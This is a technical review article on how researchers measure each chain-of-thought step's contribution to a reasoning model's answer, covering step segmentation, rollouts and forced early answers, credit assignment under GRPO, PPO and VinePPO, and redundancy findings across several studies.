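# Measuring How Much Each Step of a Chain of Thought Contributes to the Answer

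## Chains of thought, their steps, and what "contribution" can mean

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. The model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it mostly by rewarding correct final answers. These models were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). They are now ordinary products, and Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists several current models whose chain of thought users cannot turn off.

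A chain of thought, or trace, reads much like scratch work. The model restates the question, tries an approach, checks a result, drops the approach and starts another. OpenAI says its own models' traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

The most obvious reason to ask what each step of a chain of thought contributes is money. Providers charge for the tokens in the trace as they do for those in the answer, and OpenAI advises developers to start by reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the two together. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* that a trace also uses waiting time, processor time and energy, and that a three-step problem can produce a thirty-step trace. If many of those steps contribute nothing to the answer, a shorter trace would work as well.

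Developers also want step scores for training. A reward for the final answer applies to the whole trace, so they need a score for each step to encourage useful steps or discourage useless ones. *StepWiser* (2025) trains models to judge individual steps, and *ATTNPO* (2026) supervises training step by step to make reasoning more efficient.

People also want to understand what the model is doing, which is still disputed. Quanta Magazine recalls that a team at Apple described these models' reasoning as an illusion, with accuracy collapsing under surprisingly simple conditions, and that the models were soon winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Reading the trace does little to settle the dispute. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give an example from a competition geometry problem. In one step, the model wrote that there might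 be an error in the problem's setup and proposed to check it. In a later step, it wrote that there might be an error in the coordinates of one point. The two sentences look alike, but the first did not change the model's chance of reaching its correct final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

### Prefixes, rollouts and an invented example

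A model draws its tokens at random, so it can produce different traces and different answers when given the same question twice. A "52% chance" of an answer means that 52% of runs would end in that answer if the run were repeated indefinitely under the same settings. Researchers estimate this share by repeating the run a limited number of times and counting.

They can also start the repetition partway through a trace. A prefix is the question plus all steps up to a given point. If the question is *x* and the steps are *s1*, *s2* and so on, the prefix after two steps is *x*, *s1*, *s2*. The model can continue from a prefix as it normally would, through further steps to an answer, and each complete continuation is a rollout. Du and colleagues draw 50 rollouts at every step of a trace and record how many reach the answer of interest.

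The alternative is to stop the reasoning at the end of the prefix and request an answer immediately. Zhai and colleagues do this by inserting the marker that ends the model's thinking phase, followed by a short request for the final answer. This forced answer depends on what the model can do with the text it already has, because it can't write more reasoning first.

In an invented example, a model is asked what 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost 2 euros. It writes four steps and answers 8 euros.

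- *s1*: "I need the price of 12 pens."
- *s2*: "12 pens make 4 groups of 3."
- *s3*: "4 × 2 = 8."
- *s4*: "Check: 12 × 2/3 = 8."

Suppose that someone has measured both probabilities at every prefix, with so many repetitions that sampling error is negligible.

| Steps in the prefix | Probability that a forced answer is 8 | Probability of reaching 8 when free to continue |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.40 | 0.96 |
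| *s1* | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| *s1*, *s2* | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| *s1*, *s2*, *s3* | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| *s1*, *s2*, *s3*, *s4* | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The columns differ widely in the top row. A model that must answer immediately gets 8 in 40% of runs. When it can write before answering, the same model gets 8 in 96% of runs, because it can produce the grouping and the multiplication itself. The columns converge toward the bottom because there is hardly anything left to write.

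Each number in the table is for a prefix, meaning all the text from the question up to some point, rather than for *s2* or *s3* alone. Getting a number for a single step requires deciding what counts as a step and then comparing the numbers for different prefixes.

### Cutting a trace into steps

A model generates a chain of thought as tokens, and researchers divide it into steps. *TRACES* (2026) reviews how they do this and reports no consensus on what a reasoning step is. Sentences are an obvious unit, but in mathematics a single move often spans several sentences.

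According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of the literature splits chains of thought into steps at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this practice by citing PRM800K, a large collection of solutions in which human annotators labelled newline-separated steps. The rule is easy to apply and reproduce, but it fails in predictable places, because a blank line can fall inside a piece of code, in the middle of a multi-line derivation, or between the items of a simple list of cases. *Reasoning Jury* therefore splits at a blank line only when the text before it ends in a full stop, a question mark or an exclamation mark.

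Other rules look for discourse markers, words that signal a turn in the text. Zhai and colleagues first split at blank lines, then before any sentence that opens with a word such as "So", "Therefore", "Wait" or "However", and finally merge every piece of fewer than 12 words into the piece before it. *When2Think* (2026) uses a two-level scheme from earlier work, in which "Wait" or "Alternatively" opens a new "thought" and each thought contains several steps. *ATTNPO* counts most marker phrases as boundaries only after a blank line, but counts "Wait" and similar markers everywhere. It keeps the segments they open separate from the preceding text because such segments often contain redundant checking. This is sensible if the aim is to trim checking, but it builds an expectation about which text is superfluous into the procedure before anything has been measured.

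A language model can also split the chain into steps. *StepWiser* instructs a model to give each chunk a single purpose and one unbroken line of logic, and to start a new chunk when, say, solving for a variable gives way to verifying the result. The resulting chunks are closer to what a human reader would call steps, but the method requires an extra model and introduces that model's errors. Simpler rules do not always do much worse. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared a marker-based parser with segmentation by GPT-5 Mini on 545 traces from a set of difficult science questions. The two agreed on 91.5% of the pieces, and nearly all the rest were pieces that the parser had failed to split. However, each model needed its own list of markers, because models use different words when they change direction.

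The number of steps depends heavily on how a trace is divided. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) divided the same 100 traces in two ways and got 111.7 units per trace from paragraphs and 182.3 from sentences, 1.63 times as many. The same rule can also give very different counts for different models. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the rule of Zhai and colleagues yields an average of 21 steps per correct trace for DeepSeek-R1 and 62 for a Qwen3 model. Readers therefore need to know both the rule and the model to interpret a finding that some percentage of steps is dispensable.

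The rule can also determine which problems a study includes. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), an attempt to reproduce an earlier result, asked its models to put each reasoning step on its own line and excluded any problem whose trace had fewer than two recognisable steps. This excluded no problems for two of the models, but it excluded 185 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (14%) for a Mistral model. The original study used a different rule and reported no exclusions.

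Measures that describe a share of the whole trace are probably less sensitive to how the trace is divided into steps than measures that score one step. Zhai and colleagues tried four merging thresholds from 6 to 24 words on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the share of trailing steps that the model could do without stayed between 75.7% and 76.3%. This is only slightly reassuring, because they varied one part of a three-part rule on one model. All four figures are also about seven points above the 69.0% that the paper gives as its main result for the same model and problems, and the paper does not explain the gap. A single step's score can depend more on the division. For example, if a four-sentence paragraph raises the chance of a correct answer, dividing it by sentence may assign the whole gain to one sentence or spread it over all four.

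In the pens trace, for example, all four steps are shorter than 12 words, so the rule would merge them into one. The table would then keep only its top and bottom rows, and there would be no separate *s2* or *s3* to measure.

### Three choices behind every measure

A measure of contribution also needs a target, which can be either the correct answer or the answer the model gave. These are the same in the pens trace, but they differ when the model answers incorrectly. Suppose it had written "12 pens make 3 groups" and ended with 6 euros. That step pushes the model away from the correct answer and toward the answer it gave, so its contribution is negative by the first standard and positive by the second. The first is useful for training a better model, and the second for explaining why the model answered 6.

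Du and colleagues define both versions but mostly use the model's own answer, because they are interested in how the model actually behaves. Zhai and colleagues avoid the difference by measuring only the traces that end in a correct answer, 1,880 of the 2,520 they collected. Their figures therefore don't show how much of a failed trace contributed nothing and how much of it caused the error.

A second decision is what to compare the step with. One option is to compare it with no step at all, by deleting *s2* or stopping just before it and checking whether the answer changes. Another is to replace it with an altered step. If "4 groups" becomes "5 groups", the answer should move toward 10 if the model relies on the step, but not if it has worked out the price by other means. A third option is to compare the step with others the model might have written at that point. After *s1*, it might have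 continued with "One pen costs 2/3 of a euro", which also leads to 8.

The same step can be necessary under one of these comparisons and contribute nothing under another. Du and colleagues discuss a model that is evaluating a logical expression and is strong enough to reach the right answer from any point in its trace. A step that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, in the sense that a substantively different result there might have led to a wrong answer. But the step adds nothing compared with what the model would normally write next, because the model was going to succeed anyway. They regard this zero as correct, since the step provides no new information about the outcome. That seems right for someone looking for the point where success or failure was decided, but it would mislead someone who took the zero to mean that the step could be deleted.

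The remaining decision is which other steps to hold fixed. Experiments nearly always keep the steps before the one under study, but they may keep or discard the steps after it. Zhai and colleagues do both. Their main procedure cuts the trace at some point and discards everything that follows, while a supplementary one, leave-one-out deletion, removes a single step and keeps all the others.

Cutting the pens trace after *s2* leaves no 8 anywhere in the text, so the model has to do the multiplication itself, whereas deleting only *s3* leaves "= 8" in *s4* for the model to copy. The two experiments could therefore give opposite answers about whether the trace needs *s3*, and each would be right about the change it tested. Zhai and colleagues call deletion the stricter test because it tests whether one particular step is necessary. However, a step can fail that test merely because the model repeated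 its result later.

If a method removes the later steps, it must also specify what replaces them. With a forced answer nothing does, while with rollouts the model writes new steps, which may supply whatever the prefix lacked. The two columns of the table differ only in this respect, and in the top row their values are 0.40 and 0.96.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all of these experiments require reading the full trace, cutting it at a chosen point, sometimes changing it, and restarting the model from there. Open-weight models allow this because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Du and colleagues use Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Zhai and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 and three other open-weight models, one with 7 billion parameters.

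Rollouts take so much compute that researchers tend to study small models and short traces. This leaves the least evidence about the longest traces, where one would most like to know what all the text is for. At 50 rollouts per step, a trace of 300 steps takes 15,000 continuations. Du and colleagues report mainly on models with the long-reasoning mode off, whose traces run from dozens of steps to somewhat over a hundred. With the mode on, traces run from hundreds of steps to more than a thousand, so they tested only the smallest model that way and left out traces of more than 600 steps, about a fifth of the total.

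The problems are mostly mathematical. A program can check a numerical answer thousands of times, which is much harder to do for an essay or a legal opinion. Zhai and colleagues used 60 grade-school problems and 150 competition problems. Du and colleagues drew 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and ran one non-mathematical experiment, on 100 moral judgements about everyday conduct.

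Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on the strongest closed models. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but on recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 it is off by default. They pay for the full hidden trace whether or not they request the summary. The answer comes with an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which developers must pass back unchanged in later turns. Requests that try to elicit the reasoning in the visible answer may be refused.

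OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and provides summaries only to developers who ask for them. From version 6.2 on, its system drops stored reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it. OpenAI describes this as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, but it also hinders anyone who wants to change a prefix and observe the effect. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini models, which by default return only the final output, with an optional summary and an encrypted record of the reasoning. Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, an Indonesian-language guide that covers the newer Gemini 4 models, also describes summaries.

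Access to full chains of thought used to be wider. According to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries. A summary can't replace the full trace for measuring each step's contribution. Another model writes the summary, so its sentences may not correspond to the steps of the trace, and nobody can restart the original model from the middle of a summary. For now, then, only the companies that run Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can directly test whether a result from a small Qwen3 model holds for those models.

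## Why the final answer does not label the steps that led to it

When a model answers "8 euros" to the pens question, a program can compare the answer with the correct one and return 1 or 0. The program does not score the step "12 pens make 4 groups of 3" or the check at the end. The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a result that arrives only at the end. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a core challenge of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. Other common training methods give feedback much more often, though not always about how useful each step was.

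### A loss for every prediction

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and someone has supplied the correct one. Its loss on one example is

loss = −log *p*(correct label)

With natural logarithms, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. A thousand labeled photographs produce a thousand separate losses. If each step of a trace came with a label such as "helped" or "didn't help", developers could train on steps in the same way. Process reward models, which score individual steps, need labels of roughly this kind.

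In image classification, too, the label "cow" applies to a whole photograph, and the loss doesn't reveal whether the classifier relied on the animal or on the grass around it. Backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, can do the same for each pixel. But sensitivity to a small change is a poor guide to contribution. If a photograph contains two clear cues, removing either one may barely change the classifier's output. Like the steps of a trace, pixels have no individual labels. But a reasoning model writes its own steps, whereas a classifier receives its pixels from outside, and training has to make some of those steps more likely and others less likely.

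Next-token training, in which a model learns to predict existing text, seems to offer feedback on every step. Each token has its own loss:

loss at token *t* = −log *p*(token *t* | all the text before it)

A token's loss measures how predictable the token was. In the pens trace, "8" is almost certain after "4 × 2 =", so its loss is close to zero, although the step that contains it raises the chance of a correct forced answer from 0.70 to 0.98. The opening words "I need" contribute nothing to the answer, but their loss is larger because they could just as well have been "Let me". Training on worked solutions, usually called supervised fine-tuning, doesn't correct for this mismatch. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares training methods by the weight they place on each token, and for supervised fine-tuning that weight is always 1.

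A low loss can even accompany worse training material. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) found this in *Compress-Distill*, where they trained small "student" models on the traces of larger "teachers". Two teachers each wrote about 283,000 correct traces, and two other models rewrote these to 8.6–21% of their original length. The students learned to reproduce the original traces, the rewritten ones or the answers alone.

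With Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher, lower loss went with higher accuracy. A 9-billion-parameter student finished with a loss of 0.314 on the original traces and 0.422 and 0.478 on the two rewritten sets, and its accuracy fell in the same order. With gpt-oss-120B as the teacher, the larger students reached a lower loss on the rewritten traces but answered more questions correctly after training on the originals. Training on answers alone gave the 9-billion-parameter student the lowest loss of all, 0.289, but its accuracy was at most 78.1%, compared with 86.2% when the same training method was used on the original traces.

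The rewritten traces might have worked as well as they did only because they were shorter, so Griot and colleagues added a control. They cut off each original Qwen trace at the length of its rewrite and kept the final answer. The truncated traces produced a lower loss than the rewrites in all seven combinations of student and training method, but overall accuracy was lower in four of the seven and slightly higher in the other three.

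The gap is much wider in mathematics. Students trained on the truncated traces did worse in all seven comparisons, and one 20-billion-parameter student scored 45.3%, against 87.8% when trained on the rewrites. The overall averages include many multiple-choice questions in medicine and general knowledge, where truncation did less damage. Losses on different texts are not strictly comparable, and the experiment compared whole training sets rather than single steps. Still, the truncated traces were easier to predict and, at least in mathematics, much less useful for training.

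### One reward for the whole trace

Reinforcement learning on final answers does measure usefulness, but only for the trace as a whole. The model writes several traces, a program marks their answers, and training makes the tokens of the successful traces more likely. The most popular algorithm for this, according to Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO samples a group of traces for the same question, gives trace *i* a reward *r_i*, and calculates

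*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The number *A_i* is called the advantage of the trace. It differs from the advantage of a step, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. Every token in trace *i* receives the same *A_i*. *DRACO* (2026) explains that *A_i* multiplies the change that would make each token more likely in its context. A positive *A_i* therefore makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect.

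Suppose a weak model attempts the pens question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Every token of a correct trace receives an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and every token of a wrong one receives (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If a share *q* of the group is correct, these advantages are √((1 − *q*)/*q*) and −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)). *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) also writes the advantage in terms of *q* and notes that it is the same for every token in a response.

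Suppose one of the correct traces contained the step "12 pens make 3 groups", followed later by "Wait, 12 ÷ 3 is 4". The false step receives +1.73, the same as the correction. Suppose also that one of the wrong traces found the four groups but then contained "4 × 2 = 6". Its correct grouping receives −0.58. *TACO* (2026) describes the same two errors in models that write and run code as they reason. The update reinforces the code whenever the trace ends correctly, even if running it contributed nothing, and penalizes sound early reasoning when a later tool call makes the answer wrong. *Know When to Stop* (2026) adds that a trace can drift away from a correct answer and return to it. An outcome reward reinforces that detour too, although it wasted computation.

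Kazemnejad and colleagues illustrate this mismatch with a real trace. A model had to find the ratio *a*/*b*, given that (2 − 7*i*)(*a* + *bi*) is purely imaginary. Its estimated chance of success was 0.4 before it wrote anything, and an introductory sentence didn't change that. Expanding the product raised the chance to 1.0, where it stayed for the remaining three steps. The expansion therefore accounts for the entire increase of 0.6. GRPO would subtract the average reward for the question from this answer's reward of 1, which also gives about 0.6, then divide by the standard deviation and apply the normalized value to all five steps.

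The two totals agree for a general reason. If *V*0 is the value before the first step, *V*1 the value after it, and so on until the final answer fixes the value at the reward *r*, the step advantages add up to

(*V*1 − *V*0) + (*V*2 − *V*1) + … + (*r* − *V*n) = *r* − *V*0

Adding the step advantages cancels all the intermediate values, so the sum depends only on the final reward and the starting value. Infinitely many sets of step advantages have the same sum. Choosing among them requires the intermediate values, which can't be determined from the final answer alone.

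*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this uniform credit from the theory behind the algorithm. All the reward arrives at the end, so the reward still to come is the same from every position in a finished trace. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which estimates the value of the question before any reasoning. The paper presents equal credit as a consequence of rewarding only the output, but it also depends on using the group mean as the baseline. Subtracting the value of each prefix instead would give different numbers, *r* − *V*0 at the start, *r* − *V*1 after one step, and so on. GRPO doesn't do this because it has no estimate of those values.

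If all eight traces in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. The stronger model in the previous section's table solves the pens question in 96% of runs, so about 72% of its groups of eight would be entirely correct.

### At most one bit per trace

Information theory gives another way to see how little a mark on the final answer can reveal. A yes/no result that comes out "yes" with probability *p* carries, on average,

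*H*(*p*) = −*p* log2 *p* − (1 − *p*) log2(1 − *p*) bits

Checking whether the final answer is correct gives at most 1 bit of information on average, when the success rate is 50%. It gives 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% and 0.24 bits at 96%. There are 16 ways to label the four steps in the pens trace as helpful or not. If all were equally likely, identifying the right one would take 4 bits, and labelling a trace of 100 steps would take 100 bits.

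The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the same formula in *bits per sample* to compare two kinds of feedback. A learner who assigns the right answer a 25% probability gains −log2(0.25), or 2 bits, from being told the answer, but at most 0.81 bits from being told whether a guess was right.

The difference is far larger for long traces. Toby Ord calculates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that next-token training provides perhaps 3 bits per token late in training, while a yes/no reward on a trace of more than 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord cautions that these are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that some information is worth more than other information. Scoring partial success would raise the limit for the reward.

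Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes the argument more precise. In a basic update from the policy-gradient family, which includes GRPO, the trace determines the direction of the change and the reward enters only through the advantage, so the update can't carry more information about what earns reward than the advantage does. Thinking Machines therefore expected such training to need very few adjustable parameters. In one experiment, it trained on roughly 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 samples each. At one bit per sample, that allows at most about 320,000 bits. Training an add-on with about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the model. The result agrees with the bound, though small add-ons might suffice for other reasons. Thinking Machines also limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, since other algorithms could conceivably extract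 more from the same trace.

Reinforcement learning works well despite the few bits it gets from final answers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that it often produces strong gains within ten updates, and that training a model on its own successful traces, with a loss on every token, works less well. Its explanation, which it labels speculative, is that the few bits concern the result developers want, while most next-token bits concern wording that makes no difference to the task. This is a persuasive account of the efficiency, but it doesn't make the steps any easier to tell apart, because those few bits still describe the trace as a whole.

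### Averaging over many traces

A better defence of outcome rewards is that training uses many traces. A useful step will appear more often in correct traces than in wrong ones, while an empty phrase will appear equally often in both, so the useful step should receive more credit overall. The mathematics supports this. Mishra and colleagues note that the reward of a single rollout is an unbiased estimate of how good an action was, meaning it is right on average, but has high variance. Contributions from other steps enter every update but cancel over many samples. The guarantee that the estimate is unbiased applies to the plain policy-gradient method, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much weight each question gets.

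*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) shows where the variance comes from. If *a_t* is the part of the trace's advantage that token *t* really earned, then GRPO multiplies that token's update by

*a_t* + (the sum of what all the other tokens earned)

The bracketed term is noise for token *t*. If a trace has 100 steps whose contributions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the noise affecting one step has 99 times the variance of that step's own contribution.

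In the group where a quarter of the traces succeed, the number of traces needed to detect a step's effect by averaging depends on the size of the effect. An empty phrase receives +1.73 in a quarter of its appearances and −0.58 in the rest, for an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A step that raises the chance of success from 25% to 27% has an average of 0.02 / 0.433, or about 0.05, and its individual values still scatter by about 1. It would have to appear in roughly 1,900 traces before its average stood two standard errors above zero. A step that raises the chance from 25% to 85% would be detectable after a handful. A model trained on outcome rewards can therefore learn large, common improvements fairly quickly and still not learn which of hundreds of minor steps help.

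These figures assume that the same step keeps appearing in the same situation, but long traces soon diverge and few prefixes occur twice. Averaging then works only because similar steps share parameters, so an update for one unit conversion also affects others. The model changes during training, which changes the value of each step. Training can still succeed without anyone learning what a particular sentence in a particular trace contributed.

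Sampling more traces per question helps, but perhaps less than expected. Mishra and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school problems, sampling two, four or eight traces per question. Each update effectively moved the parameters in about two independent directions, regardless of the number of traces. The model still learned faster with more traces, apparently because they gave better estimates of those directions. The result comes from one small model on easy problems, where traces for the same question are probably very similar.

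### Learned value networks and what followed

Before GRPO, researchers usually handled the credit assignment problem by training a second model, called a value network, to estimate the missing values. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, uses this approach. The value network takes a prefix as input and predicts the eventual reward. The change in its prediction after a step is added estimates that step's advantage.

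Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well these networks predict the value of a partial solution in mathematical reasoning. They let the model finish 256 times from each prefix and treated the average result as the prefix's true value. They then sampled five possible next steps from a prefix and checked whether the network gave its highest prediction to the best one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The network stayed close to that level for most of the training run and improved only slightly.

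The network was well trained by the standard measure, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variation in rewards. A network can account for most of that variation by predicting high rewards for easy problems and low rewards for hopeless ones, and still fail to identify the best of five continuations of the same solution. Its errors were also larger later in the trace. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble text the network has memorised, while later ones are more varied.

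The ranking test is difficult because most steps in the data changed the chance of success little or not at all, leaving five nearly equal options to rank. But near-ties can't be the whole explanation, because estimates from fresh rollouts, the basis of the paper's own method, VinePPO, identified the best step with high accuracy throughout. VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with resampling, using nine rollouts per prefix by default, and keeps the rest of PPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems each trained model solved.

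| Model and problems | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, grade-school | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, competition | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, grade-school | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, competition | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

PPO and VinePPO differ only in their value estimates, so comparing them gives good evidence that more accurate step credit improves training. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration on the smaller model and twice as long on the larger one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy on the competition problems 3.0 times sooner on the smaller model and 1.51 times sooner on the larger one. PPO also beat GRPO, a simpler method, in every row, even though PPO's value network could barely rank steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that poor value networks could explain why simpler methods often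 do as well as PPO, but GRPO did worse in their own experiments.

Most developers kept using GRPO anyway. *DeepSeekMath* had already tested a version with a separate reward for each step. It outperformed the outcome-only version on a small model but required a process reward model. Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that rollouts from many points in a long trace take too much compute during training. They estimate each segment's credit without generating new text, by measuring how much the segment changes the model's probability of a known correct answer and reference solution. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews other attempts, including one that assigns an advantage to each segment of a trace and one that returns to learned values. *DRACO*, from September 2026, keeps GRPO's rewards and replaces only the uniform multiplier with one for each step.

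It isn't clear how far VinePPO's advantage extends to today's large models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that value functions still do worse than GRPO-style training in practice, although it cites no experiment. VinePPO's results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, which wrote much shorter solutions than current reasoning models do. Longer traces make uniform credit noisier, which increases the benefit of better step credit, but they also increase the compute needed for each set of rollouts.

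## Cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer

Forced answers are a cheap way to put a value on every prefix of a finished trace. The researcher ends the model's thinking phase after each step in turn and has it complete an opening such as "The final answer is". If *p_i* is the probability that it gives the answer of interest after step *i*, then

gain of step *i* = *p_i* − *p_(i−1)*

where *p_0* is the probability with no reasoning at all. A trace of 300 steps needs only 301 forced answers of a few tokens each, far less text than the thousands of full continuations that resampling takes.

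In the pens trace, the four steps gain 0, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.01. As with step advantages, the gains add up to the total change, which here is 0.59 (from 0.40 to 0.99).

A step's gain measures what the step adds to the text already written, so it depends on the order of the steps, although the total gain doesn't. Suppose the model had written "12 × 2/3 = 8" straight after *s1*, and the probability had jumped to 0.98. That line's gain would have been 0.58, and the grouping and the multiplication would have added the last 0.01 between them. In the original order, the same line came last, as a check, and added 0.01.

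Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced this procedure, which they called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They wanted to know whether a model had already reached its conclusion before it wrote the reasoning. Using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, they cut each trace off after each sentence, asked for the answer, and counted how often it matched the answer the model gave after the whole trace. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

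The reasoning could change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, it affected answers more than on any other set except AQuA, but raised accuracy by only one point. These traces averaged just four sentences, so we can learn little from them about the long traces of current reasoning models.

### The commitment boundary

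Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the method to three reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. They used two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They split the traces into sentences and tracked the model's own final answer, whether or not it was correct.

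Scalena and colleagues measure confidence as the probability of the first token of the forced answer. This can mislead when two answers start with the same token. If the final answer is 49 and its first token is "4", a model about to write 420 appears confident in 49. They therefore discarded traces with such collisions, about 9% of the total but 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME 2025.

Confidence mostly rose in one jump. Across 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest gain in a trace was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. The paper calls the sentence with the largest gain the commitment boundary. The pens trace has no clear boundary, since its two largest gains are 0.30 and 0.28. The 4.6 figure covers only one model on one set of problems.

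The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Before the boundary, many traces passed through confident guesses at other answers. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b traces with at least one such guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went directly to the final answer. After the boundary, confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels. The models still began sentences with "wait" and "but" about as often as before, so those words don't show that the answer is undecided.

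### The redundancy ratio

Zhai and colleagues look instead for the first forced answer that is correct. If a trace has *N* steps and the model first answers correctly after *k\** of them, then

redundancy ratio = 1 − *k\**/*N*

The ratio averaged between 61% and 93% across the eight combinations of four models and two problem sets. In six of the eight, the median trace needed only its first step. On a problem that asked for two numbers describing where log *x*² is defined, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, although its forced answer was correct after the first. In the other 85, it derived the same result repeatedly and considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. The ratio was lower on harder problems, but still ranged from 46% to 85% at the highest of five difficulty levels.

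The length of a trace limits its ratio, although Zhai and colleagues say length does not confound it. Because *k\** is at least 1, a four-step trace can score at most 75%, while a 62-step trace can score 98%. R1-Distill-7B, the smallest of the four models, needed only 1.5 steps on average for grade-school problems, but its ratio was 67.5% because its traces averaged 5.5 steps.

The ratio also depends on which model reads the prefix. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same prefixes to gpt-4o-mini, a model without a reasoning mode, the eight averages fell to between 31% and 60%. On the competition problems, DeepSeek-R1's ratio dropped from 69.0% to 58.2%, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking's dropped from 90.9% to 31.0%. They suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. A simpler possibility is that Qwen3 solved many of the problems itself from the question, since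 gpt-4o-mini was told to use only the reasoning it was shown and Qwen3 was not. A ratio of 91% therefore shows that Qwen3 could do without the later steps, but it is much weaker evidence that the opening steps contain the solution.

### Why the studies disagree

A forced answer can be correct at one point in the reasoning and change later. *Settle* (2026) gives an example in which the model's forced answer is 107, then 106, then 107 again. Under the rule of Zhai and colleagues, the necessary reasoning ends at the first 107, even though the forced answer changes after that.

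*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) uses a stricter rule, counting an answer as settled only from the point where every forced answer onward matches the final one. Lorup made Qwen3.5-9B answer after every 2,048 tokens of thinking, on a set of 1,276 hard problems and a more varied set of 2,275. Half of the traces settled within the first 36% of their length.

| Study | Traces included | Where the necessary reasoning ends | Share of the trace after that point |
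|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Correct traces | First correct forced answer | 61–93% of steps |
| Scalena and colleagues | Traces whose reasoning clearly raised confidence | Largest single gain | 32–57% of tokens (gpt-oss-20b), 77–87% (Gemma) |
| Lorup | All traces | Start of the final run of matching answers | 54% and 64% of tokens |

The choice of traces probably explains much of the difference between the first two rows. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could answer correctly with no reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning raised confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Zhai and colleagues appear to have kept such traces, since they report no forced answers from an empty trace and their count starts at one step. A problem the model could have solved immediately therefore gets *k\** = 1, the highest ratio possible for its length.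 There may be many such problems, since the median is one step in six of the eight combinations.

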